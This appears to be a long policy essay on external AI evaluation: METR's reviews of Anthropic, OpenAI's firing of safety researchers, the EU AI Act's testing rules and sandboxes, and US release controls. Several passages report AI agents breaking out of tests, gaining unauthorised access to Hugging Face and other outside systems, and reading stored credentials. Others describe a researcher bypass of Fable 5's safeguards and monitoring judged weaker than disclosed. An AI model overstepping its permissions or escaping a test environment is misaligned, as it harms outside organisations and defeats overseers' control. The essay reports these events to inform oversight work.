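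Evaluators such as METR see far more than they would under a safe harbour. METR can examine internal records and interview staff, while a researcher with an ordinary account can study only a model's answers. But METR's access does not help a doctoral student whose account Anthropic has suspended.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR later published three assessments of Anthropic, in October and November, on quite different terms.

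| METR's assessment | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| Risks from automated research, 5 November | The private risk report and other internal data | Could redact non-public information | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |
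| Speed of AI research, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redacted most of the key evidence | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

The review of misalignment was the least extensive of the three. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from that report and began before METR had its new access. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, so it may not stay low as the models improve. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the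 public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For the study of research speed, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what they saw, which included training data on computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

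METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The published evidence for this is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

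METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers know how much is missing, but they have to take METR's judgement partly on trust.

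METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate as a best guess, but it hid how close the estimate was to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which applies when AI is doubling the pace of progress or the company expects it to.

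METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), reading METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had met its own definition of dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

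Critics doubt that an invited evaluator can hold a company to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and depends on access that Anthropic can revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but METR lacks the legal powers those supervisors have. This lack of authority is a more convincing objection than the social ties, since METR's reviews have repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public. METR could do nothing, though, if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a review it disliked.

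### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators inside a company also depend on its employees to explain what they are looking at. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine records of an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

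Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, using access she had received for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove.

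Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that they had followed the rules in force at the time, while the company was still writing its policies for the investigation. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or narrow its work with METR, and asked it to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

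OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it denied the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It also said it still intended to bring in outside evaluators and agreed with the researchers' recommendations. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said each of the three had broken policy more than once and that the mishandling "went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group". That may mean contact with evaluators was part of the complaint, but OpenAI has not said so directly. METR declined to comment.

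Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and the researchers may not be the best judges of whether they leaked any. But whether or not the dismissals were justified, cautious employees will probably tell evaluators less if OpenAI leaves the rules on talking to them vague, and clear written rules would help.

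### What outsiders found that companies had missed

Companies seldom publish everything their teams find, so researchers can rarely show that a company's own team missed a particular flaw. Longpre and colleagues cite about 20 papers in which outsiders found weaknesses in AI models after release. The list is good evidence that outside testing is productive, although it includes papers by several members of that group, and some companies may already have known of the weaknesses.

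In July 2026, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organisation, Anthropic's staff discovered a set that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

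In a review published in May, METR (2026) found an error in an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how far its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, and the report counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also said the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

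Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found a fault in Claude Mythos 5's behaviour when they ran a hacking exercise with it 43 times. In nine of the runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had turned on internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the figure does not apply to ordinary customers. The figure also can't show whether Anthropic's own tests had already revealed the tendency.

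Outside testers can be useful even if they catch fewer harmful systems than the company's own team. In the example based on Gans's model, testing first beat immediate release only if the test caught at least about 75% of harmful systems. Suppose the company's team catches 70% and outsiders catch 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 1 − (0.3 × 0.7), or 79%, which is enough to make testing first the better choice. If the outsiders rely on the company's methods and data, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the combined figure could stay close to 70%. This is an argument for letting many kinds of researcher test released models, as well as giving a few evaluators deep access.

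Nobody has counted the users harmed by faults that outside researchers would have found in tests they abandoned. An estimate would require a record of those tests, which neither companies nor researchers keep.

### Misuse, trade secrets and security

Companies worry that malicious users will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, which others can review afterwards, and that anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. This answer is reasonable for tests of bias, misinformation or copied artwork, where a researcher who keeps the output private does little damage. It is weaker for tests that could produce instructions for making a biological weapon, because a later lawsuit cannot make someone forget them. Approval in advance makes sense for that small class of tests, preferably from a body other than the company.

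Trade secrets are a good reason not to publish details of how a company trains its models. Anthropic says that some of its information is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. Publishing everything METR saw might also have helped competitors speed up their research, which could make AI less safe. But the company decides what counts as secret, and it also has an interest in hiding embarrassing evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full material, which would let legislators read it without giving it to competitors. Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to restrict tests through an ordinary account, because researchers using one see only the answers that any customer could get.

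Outside evaluators can also be a security risk. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Outsiders can also make dangerous mistakes. All four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where an error had left the model connected to the internet. A company can fairly demand strong security from anyone who handles its unreleased models or internal records. That demand has little bearing on a researcher with an ordinary account, who has no confidential data to steal.

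## The EU AI Act's research exemption, real-world tests and sandboxes

Most limits on outside researchers come from company contracts and laws written for other purposes. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, deliberately separates testing from deployment. A developer may test almost any system in a laboratory but must meet a list of conditions before trying a high-risk system on real people. The Act's heaviest duties apply when the system reaches the market. In July 2026, the EU postponed those duties but left the conditions on field trials in place. Until December 2027, a company appears to have more obligations under the Act when it tests a hiring tool on real applicants than when it sells the tool to employers.

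The Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, education and policing, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. Article 5 bans a few practices, such as social scoring.

### What the research exemption covers

Article 2(6) of the Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Recital 25 in the preamble justifies the exemptions by the need to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Researchers must still obey other EU laws, including data protection law.

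The second exemption ends when the product reaches the market or goes into use, and the Act defines both events broadly. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines placing on the market as first supplying a system in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting into service means supplying it to its first user, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose. A company that ranked its own job applicants with a tool it had built could therefore be putting it into service, even if it called the first year a pilot. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption also covers accidents in which an AI agent escapes from a laboratory test.

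The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirm that laboratory research may include practices the Act bans. For example, developers may experiment with manipulative techniques that would be illegal in a consumer app, and scientists may study how people respond to subliminal messages.

Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that the exemptions fit poorly with how AI researchers work. Academics often post their code and models online alongside a paper. Article 2(6) covers putting a system into service but does not mention placing it on the market, and offering a free download might count as placing it on the market. If so, Article 2(8) would also stop applying once the model was posted. A university could reply that posting a model with a paper is not a commercial activity.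 That seems a good answer for a purely academic project but a weaker one if a company is a partner. The maximum fines, €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules and €35 million for a banned practice, may deter a university from posting a model even if it would probably win a legal dispute. If it keeps the model private, other researchers cannot test it.

### Article 60, condition by condition

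The last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines this as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act. Article 60 sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems this way outside a regulatory sandbox. If a company meets them all, the test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, so the company does not have to prove beforehand that the system complies. The Act does not address real-world tests of systems that are not high-risk, such as an ordinary chatbot, though it imposes few duties on these systems.

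The first condition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* is a testing plan that describes the trial's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. The company submits the plan to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company has approval, unless national law requires explicit approval.

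American drug trials may also start after 30 days unless the FDA objects, but the FDA has staff to review the applications. The EU said it postponed the high-risk duties partly because national authorities were set up late, so in some countries an AI test could go ahead because an understaffed authority missed the deadline.

The company must then register the trial in an EU database. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, and trials involving critical infrastructure are registered separately at national level. When a trial ends, the company tells the authority the final outcome, but Article 60 does not require anyone to publish it, so a Finnish company could repeat a trial without knowing that it had already failed in Portugal.

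Participants must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being penalised, and can ask the company to delete their data. The company must also protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test and its result must not have any negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete their data afterwards. London's early facial recognition trials would have failed the condition on negative effects, because officers stopped people in response to the alerts.

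The Act is less clear about who counts as a participant. In an example from the Commission's guidelines, a town may use Article 60 to test facial recognition in the streets during carnival, with recruited volunteers for the cameras to find. But the cameras would also scan everyone else at the carnival, and the example does not mention their consent. The Act defines the subject of a test as someone who "participates" in it. If that includes every passer-by, the town could hardly run the trial, because it would need everyone's consent. Otherwise, most of the people scanned would have no say in the test.

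Article 60 also requires that people be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is probably the article's strongest protection, but it limits what a trial can measure. If a bank tests a credit-scoring system while its staff make every loan decision as before, it can count the system's mistakes but cannot observe how they would affect people wrongly refused a loan.

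A trial may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The company can extend it by up to six more months without permission if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Unlike some economic models, which use quotas, Article 60 sets no maximum number of participants, although an authority could reject a plan that exposed too many people.

Several conditions are more administrative. The company must have an office or a legal representative in the EU, and must apply EU safeguards if it sends trial data abroad. Qualified people must oversee the trial. If the company works with a partner, such as an employer or a hospital, it must explain the trial to the partner and sign an agreement setting out each side's responsibilities.

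While the trial runs, the authority can demand information and inspect the company without warning. The company must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It must deal with the danger immediately or suspend the trial until it has done so. It is also liable for any damage under ordinary liability law. Near misses do not count as serious incidents, whereas California's old disengagement reports, despite their faults, recorded some near misses.

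### Practices that may only be tested in a laboratory

The bans in Article 5 still apply to tests under Article 60. A company cannot run a field trial of a banned form of social scoring, even if everyone involved agrees and the scores have no effect. For these practices, the Act restricts both field trials and deployment and allows only laboratory research.

Prohibiting field trials of a banned use does little harm if the objection is to the use itself. But the preamble justifies the ban on inferring people's emotions at work partly by doubts about whether such systems have a sound scientific basis, and field trials could provide evidence on that question. Employers may still use these systems for medical or safety reasons, which could produce some of that evidence, but they cannot lawfully try them on staff in the EU just to see whether they work.

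Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, which the EU adopted in July, precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images.

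A developer can hardly demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's new ban on abuse material without testing. The preamble lists red-teaming to check compliance among the legitimate activities that the ban should not prevent, but makes this depend on defences in national law. The regulation also leaves national prosecutors free to bring charges under other criminal laws. In a country without a defence for testers, a developer could therefore need test results to comply with the Act and risk prosecution for obtaining them.

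### The July 2026 changes and Article 60a

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It let companies run field trials of more kinds of product and gave them more time to comply with the high-risk rules. It also gave governments an extra year to open their regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test systems for a limited time under a regulator's supervision.

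| | Original Act | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Field trials of Annex III systems, such as hiring tools | Article 60 | Article 60 |
| Field trials of AI in medical devices, toys and lifts | Other laws | Article 60, alongside other laws |
| Field trials of AI in cars, aircraft, trains and machinery | Other laws | Article 60a, in countries that choose to allow them |
| High-risk duties for Annex III systems | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
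| High-risk duties for Annex I products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for national sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

*Article 60a* lets each country decide whether to allow field trials of products such as cars. A country that does so must write its own framework and notify the Commission before using it. The company and the authority have to agree on a testing plan, so the authority's silence does not appear to count as approval. Most of Article 60's other safeguards also apply, including consent, the time limit, inspections and incident reports.

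The condition that people can reverse the system's decisions does not carry over, probably because nobody can reverse a collision. The consent rule does not protect pedestrians such as Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's test car killed. Pedestrians have to rely on the authority to demand a good plan, and on liability law if the plan fails.

Because each country writes its own framework, companies may take their riskiest trials to the most lenient country, much as Uber moved its cars from California to Arizona. The shared safeguards limit how lenient a country can be. But under Article 60a, governments must remove practical obstacles to testing and need not publish the results.

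### A hiring tool from laboratory to market

Suppose a company builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. Hiring is on the Annex III list, so the tool is high-risk.

The company first runs the tool on 50,000 old applications in its laboratory. It has no duties under the AI Act at this point, though data protection law applies because the CVs are from real people. It can submit each CV twice, changing only the name, and measure how much a woman's name lowers the score. But it cannot find out in the laboratory whether busy recruiters will follow the ranking without thinking, or how applicants will rewrite their CVs once they know software reads them.

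For a field trial, the company finds three employers willing to take part. It writes a plan, obtains approval, registers the trial, signs agreements with the employers and asks each applicant for consent. The employers must assess applicants who refuse in the same way they usually would, or the consent would not be free. The safest design is for recruiters to decide on every application without seeing the scores, but then the company learns nothing about how recruiters react to them. It would learn more if recruiters saw the ranking and a second person reviewed every rejection before the employer filled the job.

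Six months is long enough to find some biases. If the tool shortlists 20% of men and 16% of women, the company needs about 1,450 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With 500 consenting applicants a month, half of them women, it would reach that number in just under six months. But if 5% of the applicants were disabled, it would have only 150 disabled applicants by then, and about a 25% chance of detecting a bias of the same size against them. Extending the trial to a year would raise that chance to a little under 50%.

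The company takes on the full duties when it sells the tool, if the sale is on or after 2 December 2027. It must have a system for managing risks, check its data for bias, write technical documentation and make sure that people can oversee the tool. It then assesses for itself whether the tool complies, signs a declaration that it does and attaches the CE mark that European products carry. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that the risk management system requires testing before the product reaches the market. The Act therefore requires the company to have tested the tool, even though it does not regulate laboratory tests. After the sale, the company must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents.

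Suppose the company adds a feature that judges from a video interview whether an applicant is anxious. The Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace, so the ban on inferring emotions applies.

| Stage | Tool that ranks CVs | Version that also infers emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | No duties under the AI Act | No duties under the AI Act |
| Field trial with real applicants | Article 60 conditions | Forbidden |
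| Sale before 2 December 2027 | No high-risk duties | Forbidden |
| Sale from 2 December 2027 | Full high-risk duties | Forbidden |

The third row gives companies a reason to sell early. If the company sells its first copy of the CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after the deadline without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A tool intended for public authorities still has to comply by August 2030. The provisions on field trials, however, became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. A company that wants to try its tool on real applicants before selling it therefore needs a plan, approval and everyone's consent, while a competitor that sells without a trial needs none of these under the AI Act.

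The careful company could argue that Article 60 does not bind it yet either, because the postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk. Data protection and anti-discrimination law also apply to both companies. Still, the delay has made deployment easier than field testing for more than a year, which is the opposite of what safety requires. The EU could have limited the grace period to systems that had passed a field trial.

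### What a sandbox offers

A company in a regulatory sandbox gets advice from the regulator as well as permission to test. Under Article 57, the company and the national authority agree on a plan, and the authority helps to identify risks and explains what the law requires. The authority then writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that its system complies. Other regulators must give the report positive weight, but it does not prove compliance. Participation is voluntary, and Ahern suggests that companies may stay away because the report is not proof and because they worry about confidentiality.

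*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) divides the sandbox process into 29 activities, from preparatory guidance to monitoring after the company leaves. It describes a core version limited to legal guidance and oversight, and an extended version that adds structured tests of accuracy, bias and security. A company could therefore learn much more about the law in the core version without gaining any new evidence about its system.

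Article 57 also protects participants from fines under the Act if they follow the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith. This protection adds little, because most of the Act's duties begin when a system reaches the market. A company enters the sandbox before that, when there are few duties it could be fined for breaching. In older financial sandboxes, by contrast, regulators could sometimes let a company operate without a licence it would otherwise have needed.

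The relief from fines may matter more under data protection law, which applies as soon as a company uses personal data, even in a laboratory. If the data protection authority helps to supervise the sandbox, it too must not fine a participant who follows its guidance. But another provision of the AI Act leaves that authority's powers untouched, so the two provisions may conflict. In either case, the company remains liable to anyone it harms.

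In a sandbox, the regulator can also let a field trial run longer than Article 60's limit of six months with a six-month extension. This is useful because many experiments take longer. In a World Bank survey of 73 financial sandboxes, more than two-thirds allowed tests of at least a year. Since July 2026, the company's sandbox plan has also had to include its plan for any field trial.

Article 58 requires the European Commission to write common rules so that sandboxes do not differ too much between countries, and the Commission has produced a draft. The EU's AI Office may now run its own sandbox, mainly for systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. Authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or at least summaries. They can publish a system's exit report only if the company agrees, so the public may never see the least favorable results.

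### Evidence on whether sandboxes work

The idea of a regulatory sandbox came from Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened the first sandbox in 2016. It copied the supervision of a clinical trial but had no control group, so researchers have had to look for comparisons afterwards.

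The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* (2017) said that about 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first group were moving towards a wider launch, and that at least 40% had received investment during or after their tests. These figures show that firms found the scheme useful, but not how many would have succeeded without it, because the FCA chose which applicants to admit.

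In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) used firms' entry in successive groups to address part of this problem. They found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, compared with firms that had not entered, and were more likely to survive. This comparison is much better than the FCA's own figures, although firms that expected to grow may still have applied sooner.

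Investment and survival are poor measures of safety. Investors may value a firm because the regulator has helped it correct a dangerous product, or because it now seems less likely to face a fine. A firm that sells a harmful loan could also survive longer with the regulator's help. Ahern reports other evidence that sandboxes attract investment, and mixed findings on whether they increase competition. Like Allen, however, Ahern finds little research on whether sandboxes work. Neither the FCA's report nor the study by Cornelli and colleagues measured how much harm the sandbox prevented.

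Spain began a pilot AI sandbox in 2022, before the AI Act was law, and in April 2025 it chose 12 high-risk systems to take part, including some used in employment. In December 2025 the Spanish AI agency published 16 guides to complying with the Act, based on the pilot. The guides should help companies that could not get a place, but they don't show how much harm the pilot prevented. The number of faults the pilot found in the 12 systems, and the number developers fixed before release, would be better evidence about safety.

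## Frontier AI models in 2026: limits on release and accidents in testing

The EU's AI Act regulates field trials closely and laboratory tests hardly at all, which makes sense as long as a laboratory test cannot harm anyone outside the laboratory. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were testing broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, which led developers to restrict their own tests. A few weeks before the break-ins, the American government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models because it feared what their users might do. The withdrawal restricted deployment but left most testing lawful.

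### Government access before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Those partners would normally get the model before the public, so officials could have access for more than 30 days before a general release.

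The order adds government testing of AI models. It does not forbid anyone to test or release a model, and it expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new ones. But the tests are classified, and agencies share the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so customers may never learn how a model scored.

According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Adam Conner, who wrote that article, was still asking in October which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The last question matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before release. The nonprofit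 Protect Democracy is suing for the documents (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release them.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

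Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those on its own staff. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company could not immediately check its customers' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. It could do this because it runs the models on computers it controls, which made the release reversible in Gans's sense.

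The order restricted people by nationality, whatever they were doing with the models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes it as requiring a licence before giving any foreign person access. American employees could therefore apparently keep running both models, for tests or for ordinary work. Testing did continue. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it spent the next two weeks investigating the problem with the government and with Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the safeguards.

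For foreign testers, however, the order restricted testing. Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, but the letter that exempted them did not mention Fable 5. The British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and its foreign staff would have needed a licence to test them again. Researchers with ordinary accounts lost access, like all other customers. Nationality is a poor guide to who can test a model safely, and the rule probably excluded some of the people who knew these models best.

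The joint investigation suggested that the danger was small. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that less capable models could identify the same weaknesses, and that all the models it tried, including at least eight others, could write the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone, because a malicious user could switch to another model. The withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to defend themselves. Officials could have compared Fable 5 with other models before issuing the order, since they needed only Amazon's report and access to some older models.

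Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Such filters therefore need to be combined with monitoring for repeated attempts, as Anthropic does.

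The government learned that the reported technique was probably minor. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The public learned less, and nearly all of it came from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out soon after the order that the government had not published the order's text or the reasons for it. When officials lifted the controls on 30 June, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear what had changed their minds. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

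### A voluntary scheme with a threat behind it

On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to do so. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to Axios. Conner argues that after seeing what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as voluntary, so the United States now has a licensing system that Congress never passed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. OpenAI, however, called the limited release a short-term step.

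Licensing could improve safety if officials refused releases for good reasons and explained them. Conner accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent law. The June order met few of the conditions that Mark and Scher expect courts to require of a licence to release models. There was no public standard, and an official told Congress that other agencies had conducted no review and that none was required (S&P Global (2026)). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to overturn the order.

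The secrecy also withholds information that other developers could use. When the FDA explains why it refused a drug, the company knows what to study next. If the Commerce Department had published the weakness it feared and the level of ability it considered dangerous, every other developer could have tested for both. Anthropic and its partners are instead drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale is based on how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it.

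### Use inside the company

A ban on release stops a developer from supplying a model to others, but its own engineers can keep using it. They may even use it more, because the computers that would have served customers are free. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. During a long ban, a model could keep affecting the company's security and the design of its successors, while the public would lose what it learns from the complaints and outside tests that follow a release.

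The Commerce Department's order affected internal use only by excluding foreign staff. An American engineer could apparently still let Mythos 5 work on the company's servers with as little supervision as before.

Pistillo, a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, gives four arguments that the EU AI Act covers internal deployment. The most direct is that the Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, which could include a developer's Dublin office, and systems elsewhere whose output is used in the EU. Pistillo's fourth argument, that giving staff access could count as placing a system on the market, is harder to accept, because the definition requires supply in the course of a commercial activity and a company does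 not usually trade with its own staff.

The main objection is that the Act exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo concludes that the Act covers internal use unless it meets that description. The exemption doesn't cover a model that also writes code for products or sorts job applications, because its use isn't solely for research. A model that does only AI research might qualify, although many researchers worry most about that use, because the model could help build successors that people understand less well.

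The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models when a company places them on the market, and the phrase "putting into service" refers only to AI systems, so a model that its developer never intends to sell could escape the duties on models. The Act's preamble exempts some models that companies use for purely internal processes, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Courts can use the preamble to interpret the Act, though it cannot create a duty by itself. The case for coverage therefore seems good when staff in the EU use a model for everyday work, and weak when a company keeps a model in California and uses it only to train other models.

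Senate Bill 53, a California law passed in 2025, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also send the state regular summaries of these risk assessments, which they conduct themselves. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a developer could comply fully and still have an accident that seriously harmed one other company.

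### Accidents at four developers

In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI then said the agent was its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test.

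The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, reached passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a tool the company used to monitor its security. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. In May, its models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service programmers use to share software.

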